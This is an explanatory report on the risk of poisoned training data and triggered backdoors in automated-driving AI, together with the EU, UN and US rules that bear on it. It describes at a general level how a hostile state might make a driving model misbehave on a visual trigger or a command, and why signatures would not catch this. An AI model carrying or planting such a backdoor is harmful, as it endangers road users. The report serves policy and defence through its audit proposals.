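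Criminals can make money more directly than by poisoning training data. The NIS Cooperation Group notes that real incidents involving carmakers' cloud systems have mainly been data theft or accidental data loss. In 2024, a security researcher showed that an attacker with only a license plate number could unlock a car's doors and start its engine. To extort a carmaker with a backdoor, a criminal would have to prove that it existed, which would help the carmaker find it.

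A competitor could do a rival a lot of damage through a flaw in its cars. After researchers took remote control of a car in 2015, its manufacturer recalled 1.4 million vehicles. But that case also shows that openly demonstrating an existing flaw can cause this kind of damage. A competitor caught planting a new one would risk prosecution and harm to its own reputation.

A state has the most resources and could accept a long wait. The NIS Cooperation Group's experts assessed 107 risks and placed 14 in the top category, with critical impact and medium likelihood. One is that a hostile country alters a driving system during training so that it misbehaves in certain situations abroad, at a chosen moment, or after a specific command. The ratings are expert judgments, and the group says it is "not highly likely" that a supplier's access would be weaponized.

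A state that can coerce a carmaker may not need poisoned data, because the carmaker may already be able to control its vehicles directly. In 2022, during the war in Ukraine, a tractor manufacturer remotely disabled stolen machines. In 2025, a European bus operator found an undisclosed function that let the manufacturer stop its buses. Neither case involved AI. A visually triggered backdoor would still have some advantages, because it needs no network connection when it is used and the crash might look like an ordinary perception error. A state could also use one if it had access only to a labeling firm or a model supplier.

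### What the rules require

UN Regulation 155 requires carmakers to run a cybersecurity management system that covers development, production, use and suppliers. In the EU, a manufacturer can't get a new vehicle type approved without one. According to the NIS Cooperation Group, the regulation's list of threats includes manipulated sensor inputs. The regulation sets no specific test for poisoned training data, so the carmaker has to identify poisoning as a risk and choose its own checks.

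UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to deliver software updates securely and keep track of versions. This makes it harder for an intruder to replace a model on its way to the car. But the manufacturer itself verifies what is in an update, and the NIS Cooperation Group concludes that the rules don't adequately address intentionally malicious updates. A model that learned a backdoor from poisoned data would also carry a valid signature.

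ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary international specification published in December 2024, deals more directly with training data. It gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles, including how developers should specify, check and maintain datasets. It mainly addresses unintended failures, but better records and label checks would also help against some poisoning.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to take measures against data poisoning "where appropriate", but it does not apply directly to cars. Vehicle law is listed in Section B of the Act's Annex I, and only certain provisions apply directly to products in that section, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains. Instead, the Act requires EU vehicle rules to take its high-risk requirements into account when they cover AI used as a safety component.

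It isn't obvious which parts of a self-driving car count as safety components. Fernández Llorca and colleagues point out that in machinery law, a safety component is one the product can work without, such as an emergency stop. In a self-driving car, almost every part that matters for safety is also needed for driving. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus narrows the EU AI Act's definition, according to a European Parliament summary.

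Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) dates those amendments to July 27, 2026. They postpone the high-risk requirements for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, but Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* links the 2028 date to products in Section A of the annex. Before the amendments, the NIS Cooperation Group gave August 2, 2027 as the date for the provisions on vehicle approval. The postponement for Section A doesn't settle whether the 2027 date still applies.

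Another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, excludes vehicles that Regulation 155 covers but applies to components sold separately, which can include software for automated driving.

The US Commerce Department's connected-vehicle rule, issued in January 2025, bars the sale of connected vehicles whose connectivity or automated-driving software comes from companies with certain ties to China or Russia, starting with model year 2027. This could keep out a driving model from a supplier under pressure from either government. But the rule sets no standard for checking training data, so data poisoned by a dishonest worker at an American annotation firm would not violate the supplier ban.

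The EU has moved in the same direction, but without a binding ban. The European Commission's *Toolbox to improve ICT supply chain security* (2026) recommends reducing dependence on high-risk suppliers. The NIS Cooperation Group wants such measures to cover the systems that process sensor data and make driving decisions. It also asks member states to adopt rules that let them exclude suppliers.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues propose a more direct requirement, a backdoor audit of every production model. An independent auditor would get confidential access to the model's weights, because a test without that access could miss weaknesses that a well-informed attacker would find. The auditor would use several detection methods that make different assumptions, because reliable backdoor detection is an open research problem.
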